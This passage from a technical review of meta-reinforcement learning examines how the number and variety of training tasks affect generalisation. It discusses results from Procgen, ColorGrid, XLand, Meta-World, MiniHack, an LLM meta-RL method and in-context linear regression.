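Rimon and colleagues in effect repeated the semicircle experiment with a different algorithm and more runs, and found that agents needed a similar number of training goals. Their agents still had room for improvement with 20 or 30 goals and were near-optimal with 40, while the rolling ball in the earlier experiment generalised reasonably well with about 20. These results are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different robots, episode lengths and standards for success.

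Both experiments vary the number of tasks but keep the task distribution fixed, so they are good evidence that having too few tasks can cause the failure by itself. They are much weaker evidence about how many tasks another problem would need. Half-circle tasks vary in one dimension, and small differences between them require small differences in behaviour. For a problem that lacks even one of these properties, the figure of 20 to 40 tasks is not a useful estimate, as the tile task shows.

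These are also early results, from 2019 and 2022, with small recurrent networks. Later work, such as MAMBA, has done more to change the agents than to re-examine these numbers. An experimenter could separate the effect of task dimension from the other differences between the semicircle and the square by keeping the robot and reward the same, varying the goals first along an arc and then over a disc, and testing the full range of batch sizes in each case.

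## Experiments with procedurally generated tasks

Agents on the half-circle task need only about 40 training goals, but other problems need many more. Researchers study these problems using procedural generation, in which a program turns a random seed into a complete task, such as a video-game level. They can then choose almost any number of training tasks and generate held-out tasks with the same program.

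### Levels of two video games

Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained RL² agents on modified versions of two games from Procgen, a benchmark of procedurally generated video games. In CoinRun, the agent has to reach a coin without touching lava, saws or enemies. The original game needs no exploration, so they started the agent in the middle of the level and put the coin at the far left or far right. In Heist, the agent collects keys, unlocks doors and looks for a gem. In both games, the agent sees only a small area around itself and scores 10 points for reaching the coin or gem, and nothing otherwise. Each trial consists of two episodes in the same level.

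Alver and Precup used training sets of 10 to 100,000 levels, with three runs per setting. The agents trained for 100 million steps in the regular games and 25 million in easier versions, where colours and backgrounds stay the same and mainly the layout changes. The generalisation gap closed only at about 10,000 levels. It was still large at the sizes Procgen's designers recommend, 200 levels for the easy games and 500 for the regular ones.

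An agent trained on 100,000 levels learned to adapt to new levels. It explored in the first episode, then went straight to the coin or gem in the second. This behaviour appeared only when the training set was large enough.

At the recommended sizes, the gap was smaller in Heist than in CoinRun, but only because the Heist agents also scored poorly on their training levels. Scores can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed the training score. For example, an agent that averages 3 points on training levels and 0 on new ones has a gap of 3, while one that averages 9 and 5 has a gap of 4, although it plays much better on both.

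The figure of 10,000 levels probably has more to do with playing the games than with learning to adapt. Alver and Precup report the score in the last episode, which doesn't depend on how quickly the agent reaches the target, so an agent that forgot the first episode and searched again could still get the maximum score. In CoinRun, the agent mainly has to remember which side the coin is on, but it needs a lot of skill to avoid hazards in an unfamiliar level. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, which are not trained to adapt, also need as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in Procgen games.

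Some of the overfitting may also be memorisation, because an agent that recognises a training level by sight can remember where the coin is and go straight to it in the first episode. Comparing how long the agent takes to reach the coin in the first and second episodes, on both training and new levels, would help show whether it is remembering a level from training or adapting to it.

The total number of training steps was also the same for every set size, so agents with more levels spent less time on each. In the regular games, 100 million steps allow an average of 200,000 steps per level with 500 levels, but only 1,000 with 100,000 levels. The gap may therefore close partly because the agent has less opportunity to memorise each level, although 1,000 steps may still cover several attempts, since episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds or dies. Alver and Precup found that longer training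 did not improve performance, so a shortage of training is unlikely to explain their results. A better test would train agents on 10,000 levels for long enough to repeat each one as often as in the smaller sets.

In their second experiment, they kept the number of training levels at 100,000 and trained agents on easy, mixed or hard levels, then tested them all on new levels of mixed difficulty. Training only on hard levels could prevent the agents from learning at all. In Heist, agents trained only on easy levels could generalise to mixed ones, but in CoinRun they needed mixed levels in training. Alver and Precup attribute the difference to the risks of exploration. A Heist agent can explore safely in its first episode, whereas a CoinRun agent may die before it learns anything useful for its second. Even a large training set can therefore fail to prepare an agent for the test levels if the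 training levels are all too easy or too hard.

These results cover only one algorithm. Alver and Precup also considered several others, including PEARL and MAML, but these performed poorly or needed too much time or memory.

### Varying environments and rewards separately

A new Procgen seed changes many features of a level at once, so the experiment cannot show which kind of variety the agents lacked. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues separated two kinds of variety in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, using a navigation problem called ColorGrid. The agent moves around a square grid in which every cell has its own hidden reward. A hidden permutation scrambles the cells' labels, so the agent does not see its true position. When it moves to the next cell, its observed position jumps to an unrelated part of the grid.

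Each task combines one permutation, which serves as the environment, with one grid of rewards. The agent has to learn where its movements lead and which cell gives the highest reward. The nine-by-nine version has 81 cells and therefore $81!$, or about $6 \times 10^{120}$, possible permutations. The researchers generated 10,000 permutations and 10,000 reward grids for training, and another 10,000 of each for testing. They then trained agents on various numbers of permutations and reward grids, combining every chosen permutation with every chosen grid.

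The score is the agent's return over six episodes of 80 steps, as a fraction of what an oracle would get by jumping straight to the best cell, so an agent that has to search cannot score 1. For a variant of RL², adding either permutations or reward grids improved returns on new tasks, but closing the generalisation gap required many of both.

A likely reason is that an agent can memorise whichever part of the task stays the same. If there is only one permutation, it can learn the map during training and then only has to search for the best cell. If there is only one reward grid, it can memorise the rewards and use the reward it receives to work out where it is. Both strategies fail when the memorised part changes.

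The agents learned from recordings of random movement, which Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge puts meta-RL at a slight disadvantage. In a five-by-five version, RL² did much better when it could collect its own experience. Some of its poor performance on new tasks may therefore come from training on these recordings rather than from having too few tasks.

### Learning without rewards

Faster simulators and AI-written code are making new environments easier to create, but it is still hard to anticipate every goal an agent might have to pursue. Grigsby and colleagues therefore looked for a way for agents to adapt to new rewards without training on more reward functions. They built on behaviour foundation models, which learn from experience that contains no rewards.

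Such a model describes each state $s$ by a vector of learned features, $\phi(s)$. Any vector $z$ of the same length defines a reward function, $r_z(s) = \phi(s)^\top z$, so the model can train on any number of objectives. For each $z$ it learns a policy and estimates the policy's successor features $\psi(s,a,z)$, the expected discounted sum of future features after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$. In a new task, the agent uses linear regression to find the $z$ that best fits the rewards it has received, and follows the corresponding policy.

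In ColorGrid, these models adapted to new rewards when there was only one permutation but failed when trained on several. Without an estimate of the current environment, a model learns behaviour that is a compromise between all the environments.

The researchers' hybrid, MetaBFM, adds a network that infers the environment's dynamics from recent experience. It also adds a second estimate of future reward, $Q_R$, and trains the policy to maximise

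$$(1-\alpha)\,\psi^\top z + \alpha\,Q_R.$$

$Q_R$ is trained on a mixture of two rewards, $(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{curiosity}} + \beta\,r_{\text{task}}$. The curiosity reward encourages the agent to visit new places and learn how the environment works. The policy trains with many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a user can change its behaviour afterwards:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | What the agent does |
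|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Adapts like an ordinary meta-RL agent |
| 1 | 0 | Explores |
| 0 | 0 | Infers the reward function by regression |

In ColorGrid, the regression setting avoided the overfitting seen in ordinary meta-RL when there were few training reward functions. The ordinary setting matched the meta-RL baseline when there were more.

The researchers also tested goals outside the training distribution. In one problem, the agent must find a goal on a circle while a hidden wind pushes it off course. They trained it on 80 winds and 80 goals, with no goals in one quarter of the circle. On new goals in the other three quarters, MetaBFM nearly matched the baseline. In the missing quarter, the regression setting did much better than the baseline and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training trials had only three episodes each.

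In the clearest demonstration, agents trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated walking robot's body but only one reward function, for walking forwards. On new bodies, MetaBFM's ordinary setting walked about as well as the baseline. The baseline could not adapt to rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM's regression setting improved at all three over many episodes, but it was noticeably worse than the baseline at ordinary walking.

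MetaBFM can therefore learn more from a fixed set of reward functions, but the new behaviour has to be close to what the agent already does while exploring. It failed on Meta-World's five held-out tasks in both the ordinary and regression settings. When the researchers replaced the rewards in all 50 tasks with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point, performance improved steadily in the regression setting but stayed near chance in the ordinary setting. They had chosen only points near where the agent had already moved its gripper while exploring. The Meta-World results come from a single training run, compared with at least three for the other problems.

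The agent also needs varied environments. In another ColorGrid experiment, the researchers trained the network that infers the dynamics on their largest set of tasks, then froze it and trained the rest of the agent on fewer tasks. This improved performance on new tasks when the rest of the agent had only a small training set. Small training sets therefore hurt performance at least partly by making the agent worse at recognising its environment.

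### Two pools of tasks in a three-dimensional world

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), reports the largest experiment of this kind. Its system, the Adaptive Agent, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand and uses a large Transformer as its memory. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) organise their history of meta-RL around the developments that led to this agent.

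An XLand task combines a world with a game. The world is a landscape with objects in it. The game consists of a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules for making new objects. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they are close together. The agent knows the goal, but some of the rules may be hidden, so it has to find them by experiment. Some rules are dead ends that use up objects the agent needs. The generator can produce at least $10^{40}$ different tasks.

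The team trained agents on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks and tested them on 1,000 tasks with new worlds and new games. Each agent's score was relative to that of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher than agents of the same size trained on the smaller one, especially on the tasks that were hardest for them. The larger pool helped a Transformer with 75 million parameters more than one with 23 million. The team suggests that larger models overfit more easily to the smaller pool.

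Neither agent could have run out of new tasks during its 25 billion steps of training. A filter removed tasks that were too easy or too hard, and the agent played each task that passed for 30 trials of at least 75 steps. It therefore had time for at most about 11 million different tasks, less than 6% of the smaller pool of 200 million. That an agent could still overfit to this pool may seem odd.

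What did run out was the supply of new worlds and games. The smaller pool contains every combination of 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, so the same ones come up again and again:

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Combinations | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Average training steps per combination | 125 | 1 |
| Average training steps per game | 500,000 | 50,000 |
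| Average training steps per world | 6.25 million | 500,000 |

These averages assume that the filter treated all worlds and games alike. With millions of steps in each world, an agent could learn the world's layout and use it again when that world appeared with a different game. It could also memorise which rules to use in a particular game, but neither kind of knowledge would help on the test tasks. The larger pool has 125 times as many combinations, but only 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games.

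The evidence that larger models benefit more is limited. It comes from four training runs, one for each combination of model size and pool, although the team reports that results varied little between runs in general. The number of training steps was fixed, so the larger model may have been further along in training. All four agents also began by imitating the same teacher, which had trained on the smaller pool. That may have reduced the difference between the pools. The number of worlds and the number of games rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

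A separate experiment suggests that the variety of worlds matters. The team replaced the 4,000 worlds with a single empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects, which gave 250 million tasks. In the empty room, performance began to fall as the Transformer grew beyond 42 million parameters, whereas with the varied worlds larger models continued to do better. The number of tasks was similar, so it can't explain the difference. But the two groups of agents had different teachers, and the team tested each group on its own kind of world, so the comparison is only suggestive.

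### What counts as one task

When tasks are built from parts, the number of combinations exaggerates how much an agent can learn from them. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a fixed policy's average return from every combination of $W$ random worlds and $G$ random games. The variance of that estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_{WG}^2}{WG}.$$

Here $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance in return due to differences between worlds, $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance due to differences between games, and $\sigma_{WG}^2$ is the variance due to particular combinations being unusually easy or hard. Only the last term shrinks with the number of combinations. If the developer keeps the same 4,000 worlds, adding more games does not reduce the first term.

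If worlds and games contribute equally to the variance and combinations have no effect of their own, the 200 million tasks give as accurate an estimate as about 7,400 independently drawn tasks, and the 25 billion are equivalent to about 91,000. Even if half of the variance came from particular combinations, the 200 million would be equivalent to only about 15,000. This is why 200 million combinations can't be treated as 200 million independent tasks in a PAC bound. The calculation doesn't predict how well a trained agent will generalise, because training fits the policy to those tasks. The same formula applies to ColorGrid, with permutations and reward grids in place of worlds and games, and is consistent with the finding that agents need variety in both.

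Researchers also disagree about what counts as a new task. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) released a free, two-dimensional relative of XLand with ready-made sets of up to three million tasks. They count each set of rules and its goal as one task, even though the objects move to new random positions at every reset. But in the empty-room experiment, DeepMind's team counted each starting arrangement as a separate world. If Nikulin and colleagues had fixed 5,000 arrangements for each task and counted them that way, one million of their tasks would have become five billion with the same rules.

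The number of tasks in CoinRun depends on whether a task means a whole level or only what the agent can't see at the start. Alver and Precup's 10,000 levels are drawn independently, each with its own terrain and hazards. But an agent that could already handle any terrain would only have to find out whether the coin was on the left or the right, so there would in effect be two tasks.

### Why the numbers range from tens to billions

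Much of the range in the number of tasks comes from how tasks are counted. XLand's billions of tasks are combinations of at most 500,000 games and 50,000 worlds, while a half-circle task is defined only by the angle of the goal.

The problems also require different skills. A half-circle agent knows its exact position and can move freely, so it only has to learn to search and remember. Agents in CoinRun and XLand must also interpret images and move through unfamiliar terrain, and these skills need varied training even if the hidden part of the task is simple. Task dimension matters too, but as with the bandits, it is a poor guide when a task consists of many similar parts, such as the 81 independent rewards in a nine-by-nine ColorGrid.

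Variety in the underlying rules may matter more than variety in appearance. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, argue that most generators change only superficial features of one game, so adding tasks beyond the first few hundred brings diminishing returns. Alver and Precup's agents continued to benefit from more tasks well beyond that point, but only on new levels of the same game, which is weak evidence of how they would perform in a different game.

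Wang and colleagues instead generated small MDPs with random transitions and rewards, and trained a model to imitate the best policy in each. The model needed at least 10,000 different tasks before it began to learn new tasks rather than recognise familiar ones. They also found that broader generalisation may require longer adaptation. This makes sense because an agent prepared for many possible tasks has more to rule out than one that expects only a few. A study that allows only a few episodes per task may therefore underestimate the benefit of a larger training set.

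Finally, the studies had different aims. Alver and Precup looked for the number of levels at which the gap closes, whereas DeepMind's team compared two very large pools and found that the larger one was better. That result does not show that an agent needs billions of tasks to generalise. To find out how many it needs, the team would have to start with far fewer worlds and games and increase the number of each separately.

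## Training on a short list of unlike tasks

A program can generate thousands of levels of one video game, but people usually have to design each new game or robot skill. Researchers who want an agent to learn unfamiliar tasks therefore often train it on a short list of tasks, sometimes only five or ten, with many variations of each.

### Activities and their variations

Each goal position on the half-circle defines its own MDP, so each counts as one task. By that standard, "open the drawer" is a large family of tasks, because the drawer can be in many places, but most papers on robot arms and video games call the whole family one task. Calling the family an activity and each drawer position a variation avoids the confusion.

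Agents usually find new variations of a familiar task easier than new tasks. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) argues that researchers had mostly tested meta-RL on variations, such as making a simulated cheetah run backwards instead of forwards. Success on variations is little evidence that an agent that can pick up cups will quickly learn to push buttons.

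Adding variations of each activity does not make up for having few activities, just as adding games in XLand does not make up for having few worlds. Ten activities with 50 goal positions each give an agent 500 tasks, but only ten different activities to generalise from.

### Meta-World's three tests

Meta-World, the benchmark of 50 robot-arm activities, includes tests of both kinds. In ML1, the agent trains and is tested on a single activity, such as pushing an object, and only the positions change. In ML10 it trains on ten activities and in ML45 on 45, and in both it is tested on five activities that were not in training. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

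Meta-RL agents solved the easier versions of ML1 early on. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that VariBAD succeeded every time at reaching and pushing in its first episode. The best success rate for picking up and placing an object was 44.5%. The paper suggests that episodes of 150 steps gave the agent too little time to explore during training, so this score may not reflect a failure to generalise.

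New activities were much harder. Meta-World's designers tested three algorithms in 2019, with these success rates:

| Algorithm | ML10, training activities | ML10, new activities | ML45, training activities | ML45, new activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| PEARL | 43% | 0% | 11% | 30% |

RL² did much worse on new activities than on training ones, as did PEARL on ML10. But MAML did better on new activities in both tests, as did PEARL on ML45. The most likely explanation is that the new activities happened to be easier for these agents than the average training activity. There were only five new activities, so mastering one more adds 20 percentage points to an agent's score. If an agent could master 30% of all possible activities and failed completely at the rest, its score on five random ones would have a standard deviation of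 about 20 points.

The 2019 figures are also hard to compare with later ones because the benchmark's maintainers replaced the original reward functions without properly documenting the change, as McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+*, a revision of the benchmark. The old reward for picking and placing rose to about 1,200 per step, while the new rewards for all activities stay between 0 and 10. McLean and colleagues ran MAML and RL² ten times with each set of rewards. MAML's success on new activities was about the same with both, but RL² did far worse with the old rewards, probably because it receives the raw reward as an input. Part of its poor result in 2019 therefore came from the scale of the rewards rather than a shortage of tasks. With the new rewards, the two algorithms showed no statistically significant difference, and McLean and colleagues describe overall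 performance as modest.

The held-out activities are not especially hard to learn from scratch. When the new rewards were designed, a standard algorithm trained on one activity at a time reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 within 20 million steps. The meta-RL agents, however, cannot learn the held-out activities in a few episodes.

### Recent results on new activities

Later work has improved on these scores but has not closed the gap. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports that MAML ended training with a success rate of 21.0% on the ten training activities and 13.2% on the five new ones. The agent improved on both early in training, but later specialised in the training activities. Transfer was strongest between similar activities, such as opening a door and closing one.

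*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) replaced the approximate inference of agents such as VariBAD with exact Bayesian updates. The resulting agent had a higher overall success rate on new activities than all seven other methods compared, in both ML10 and ML45. But MAML, a method from 2017, had a slightly better average rank when the methods were ranked separately on each ML10 activity (2.25 against 2.50).

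More time to adapt may not help with new activities either. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, MetaBFM was trained on ML45 with trials of two episodes. In its regression setting, with enough randomness in its reward estimates, it kept improving on the 45 training activities for 25 episodes, but its success rate on the five new ones stayed near zero at every level of randomness tested.

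Demonstrations make the problem easier, but a large gap remains between success on training activities and success on new ones. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes an agent that learns by imitation instead of trial and error. It succeeded in 87% of attempts on the training activities of ML10 and 79% on those of ML45. On new activities, after fine-tuning on a few examples, it succeeded in 57% of attempts for ML10 and 38% for ML45.

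Papers also differ in whether the agent can see the goal's coordinates. *METTA* (2026) follows a convention in which they are hidden in ML1 but visible in ML10 and ML45, whereas McLean and colleagues describe them as hidden in all the meta-RL tests. An agent that can see the goal only has to work out what to do there, so ML10 scores from different papers may measure performance on different problems.

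### Learning a new dungeon game from a demonstration

Few studies of unlike tasks vary the number of training tasks. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) did so in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, using MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games that include mazes, rivers and lava crossings. They trained a Transformer to predict the actions of expert agents. Each training sequence contained several recordings of the same level, so the model could learn to use earlier recordings to choose actions. In a new game, it received one expert demonstration and then played with its weights unchanged.

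Average returns on five unseen games rose as the number of training games increased from one to eight, then levelled off. The model also improved when it had no demonstration, so part of the gain came from better general play rather than better use of the demonstration. Raparthy and colleagues suggest that the benefit of more training games may depend on how similar they are to the test games.

Their analysis of eight unseen games supports this. They measured how often the model copied the expert's action in situations that the demonstration covered, and compared this with its return:

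| Unseen games | Copied the expert | Return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, an easier memory game | Often | High | The model learned from the demonstration |
| Two large mazes | Rarely | High | It had trained on a smaller maze of the same type |
| A river crossing, a harder memory game | Often | Low | A small mistake could be impossible to undo |
| A lava crossing, a hide-and-seek game | Rarely | Low | The game was too different from the training games |

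More training games would probably help most with the lava crossing and hide-and-seek, but only if some of the added games resembled them. They might do little for the river crossing, where the model could already predict what the expert would do. An average that levels off at eight games can hide these differences.

Training on one game can be enough for transfer to another. In a preliminary experiment, Raparthy and colleagues trained a model on sequences of several recordings from 100,000 levels of a game about walking through a series of rooms, then tested it on Labyrinth with one demonstration. Its return was 0.78. A model trained on single recordings had a return of −0.32, so the format of the training data mattered a great deal for this pair of games.

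These results do not carry over directly to meta-RL, because the demonstration shows the model where to go. A meta-RL agent would have to find that out by exploring, and a longer list of training games might affect its exploration differently.

### Fine-tuning instead of meta-learning

An agent can also prepare for new activities without learning how to adapt. In multi-task pretraining, one policy learns all the training activities together. Fine-tuning then continues ordinary reinforcement learning from that policy's weights on a new activity. Mandi and colleagues found that multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning did as well as meta-RL or better on three benchmarks where the agent sees images.

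The clearest test on new activities used RLBench, in which a simulated robot arm is rewarded only for completing an activity. Mandi and colleagues chose 11 activities and held out five of them in turn, training on the other ten each time. Multi-task pretraining did as well as Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, and much better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch. PEARL started at about the same level as the other pretrained agents but did not improve with experience.

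Mandi and colleagues suggest that PEARL's task encoder never had to learn anything useful. The ten training activities involve different objects, so a single image shows which activity the agent faces. Yin and colleagues described this condition for memorisation in supervised meta-learning. A list of very different activities can therefore be worse training for adaptation than a set of variations that look alike.

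Pretraining was much less useful on Atari games. The agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps to learn each of five others. Training from scratch was competitive overall. Reptile pretrained on ten games clearly beat training from scratch in Assault but did worse in Ms Pacman and Beam Rider. Atari games differ in their controls, objects and goals, so skills from one may be useless or harmful in another.

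Mandi and colleagues also tested variations of a single game, using levels of CoinRun. Fine-tuning worked best with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training levels, while RL² did not improve during testing. But each agent had two million steps on every test level, far more than the few episodes for which RL² is designed. The experiments show that multi-task pretraining is a good starting point for further training, but they do not show that it helps an agent adapt within a few attempts. If a developer can do the extra training, multi-task pretraining is simpler than meta-RL and takes less computation. Mandi and colleagues list the small number of training activities in RLBench and Atari as a limitation.

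### A language model trained on five games

The most successful transfer from a short list of tasks comes from a language model that had already learned a great deal before training on them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3, whose weights are freely available, using a method they call ORBIT. The model plays three episodes of the same game instance, such as three rounds of Hangman with the same hidden word. Its input includes a transcript of the earlier episodes, and its reward is the number of episodes in which it succeeds. As with RL², the weights stay fixed at test time.

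The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with 512 instances of each. The test games were Maze, in which the model sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, in which it has to work out a hidden sequence. There were 256 instances of each. Lin and colleagues compared ORBIT with the original model and with one trained on the same five games by ordinary reinforcement learning, one episode at a time. These are the success rates in the third episode for the version with eight billion parameters:

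| Training on the five games | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| One episode at a time | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT (three linked episodes) | 55% | 59% |

In Mastermind, only training on linked episodes helped. In Maze, ordinary training produced 23 of the 33 points of improvement and most of the change in exploration. After failing in the first episode, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new positions in the second, compared with 4.1 after ordinary training and 4.7 with ORBIT. The ten-point difference between the two trained models has a standard error of about four points from the choice of mazes alone, treating the two results as independent. Differences between training runs could add to this uncertainty.

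Larger models did better, especially in the third episode, and the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model from OpenAI. To compare sizes, Lin and colleagues scored each model at the point in training where its third-episode success rate was highest, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

It is hard to tell how much of the transfer comes from the five games. The original model's 22% and 27% are due to its earlier training, but the improvement over those figures also depends on that training. The instructions explain each game in English and tell the model to use what it learned in earlier episodes, so it never has to work out what kind of task it faces. Its pretraining text probably also included material about mazes and Mastermind. A network without language pretraining could not serve as a control, because it could not read the instructions.

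The training was short, which suggests that the model mainly learned to use abilities it already had. It received 100 updates, each based on 64 attempts in groups of four, so it practised on about 1,600 instances, fewer than the 2,560 available. That seems too little to teach logical deduction from scratch, but it could be enough to teach a model to check its earlier attempts before choosing a move.

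The test games are also not entirely new. Mastermind, a test game, resembles Wordle, a training game, because both require the player to infer a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. This similarity cannot explain the whole result, since the model trained one episode at a time also practised Wordle and became slightly worse at Mastermind. It may still have helped ORBIT's use of earlier episodes transfer to Mastermind. Training without Wordle would test this, and testing on newly invented games would reduce any help from the model's pretraining data. Lin and colleagues used only five training environments and propose increasing both their number and diversity.

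ORBIT's five games are not comparable with Meta-World's ten or 45 activities, because a language model is trained on the games last, after exposure to a vast amount of text about other games and problems. A model with relevant pretraining may need few tasks, but this is not evidence that a robot arm trained from scratch would need equally few.

### Separating the number of activities from everything else

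McLean and colleagues came closest to directly testing the effect of the number of training tasks in Meta-World, by adding ML25, an intermediate set of 25 training tasks. MAML performed about the same with 10, 25 and 45 training tasks. The simplest interpretation is that the number makes little difference in this range. But MAML often fails even on its training tasks, so it may have had few skills to transfer regardless of how many tasks it trained on.

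Interference, in which learning one activity undoes what the network has learned about another, could also cancel out a benefit from variety. McLean and colleagues tested agents that are told which activity they face and are scored on the activities they trained on, so the results don't measure generalisation to new activities. With the new rewards, one method's success rate fell from 85% with ten activities to 66% with 50, and another's fell from 83% to 65%. McLean and colleagues think limited network capacity explains a similar decline in a third agent. Some of the decline may instead come from harder activities among the additional 40.

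Difficulty changes with the list in other ways. To build the 25-activity set, McLean and colleagues took 12 activities that an agent trained on all 50 had solved and 13 that it had not. ML10 and ML45 also use different sets of five test activities. The amount of practice per activity varies as well. You and Kurniawati trained for 20 million steps on ML10 and 50 million on ML45, which is 2 million steps per activity on ML10 and 1.1 million on ML45.

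The revised benchmark lets users choose their own activities, so an experimenter could use it to remove most of these differences. They could set aside ten of the 50 activities for testing and draw many random training lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 from the rest, keeping the number of steps per activity constant. Each agent's success on its training activities would show whether it had learned anything to transfer. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would help to reveal interference. Longer lists would still tend to contain something closer to each test activity, but with random lists that is part of the effect of having more tasks, just as more goals on the half-circle leave smaller gaps.

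## Parallel experiments in supervised prediction

When a reinforcement-learning agent fails on a new task, it is often unclear whether it searched badly, misread what it found or acted badly on a correct reading. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by studying generalisation to new tasks without actions or rewards. A network reads a series of examples from one task and predicts the next answer while its weights stay fixed. This is in-context learning, the supervised counterpart of the way an RL² agent adapts. Researchers draw $N$ training tasks once, train the network on them and test it on new ones. If the problem is simple enough, they can also compare the network's predictions with the exact predictions of an ideal Bayesian predictor.

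### Two ideal predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a vector $w$ of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. An example consists of eight random inputs $x$ and an answer $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. A Transformer, a network that can use everything earlier in a sequence, receives up to 16 examples and predicts each answer from its inputs and the examples before it.

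The best predictor for the training tasks uses the $N$-point prior. After $k$ examples, it estimates the task as a weighted average of the training tasks:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(y_j - w_i^\top x_j\right)^2\right).$$

The better a training task fits the examples, the more weight it gets. Later papers call this the memorising predictor. The best predictor for the whole task distribution, the generalising predictor, is ridge regression:

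$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here each row of $X$ holds the inputs of one example, $y$ lists the answers and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a line to the examples and shrinks its coefficients slightly towards zero. The training tasks do not appear in the formula.

More examples can improve ridge regression's estimate while making the memorising predictor's worse. Suppose each task is a single slope, the training slopes are −1, 0.5 and 2, and a new task has a slope of 1.4. Suppose also that every input is 1 and there is no noise. After one example, the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 1.57 and ridge regression estimates 1.12. After ten, ridge regression has improved to 1.37, but the memorising predictor has moved to 2.00 because it now assigns nearly all probability to the closest training task.

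### When the Transformer leaves the N-point prior

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer on 128 million sequences, regardless of the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the memorising predictor, being close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, the network began to do better than the memorising predictor on new tasks and worse on training tasks. It therefore generalised only because it did not fully minimise its training loss.

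This change was gradual, but a threshold appeared when the researchers also varied the amount of training for each number of tasks. With $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, extra training encouraged memorising and moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression, whereas with $2^{15}$ tasks or more it moved them closer. The threshold, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, was the same whether the extra training came from larger batches or more steps.

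A smaller, four-layer Transformer had a lower threshold of about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks. With fewer tasks, the network approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. With more, its learning curves resembled those of a network trained on unlimited tasks, even after the researchers quadrupled the training time.

Raventós and colleagues tested one natural explanation, that the network cannot store so many tasks precisely and blurs them together. They replaced each point of the prior with a Gaussian bump, the same kind of smoothing that Rimon and colleagues used in their density-estimation theory, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The smoothed predictor beat the unsmoothed one, but the Transformer beat both.

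The Transformer's threshold also grew much more slowly with task dimension than density estimation would suggest. It roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in eight dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. This is less surprising given that ridge regression doesn't need a detailed estimate of the task distribution. Simchowitz and colleagues likewise found that far fewer tasks are needed when the distribution's general form is known.

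Enlarging the four-layer network raised its threshold, which fits DeepMind's finding that larger models benefited more from a larger pool of XLand tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

Passing the threshold helps only with new tasks of the same kind. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) reports that training on up to a million linear tasks did not improve performance on quadratic functions or on functions computed by small neural networks. The variety of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 models trained on 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from narrow or wide ranges of directions. Some of these models failed even on new tasks from the training range, and others succeeded there but failed outside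 it.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already found a similar transition in image classification. They made each task from a standard set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random linear projection and shuffling the labels. The Transformer read scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image.

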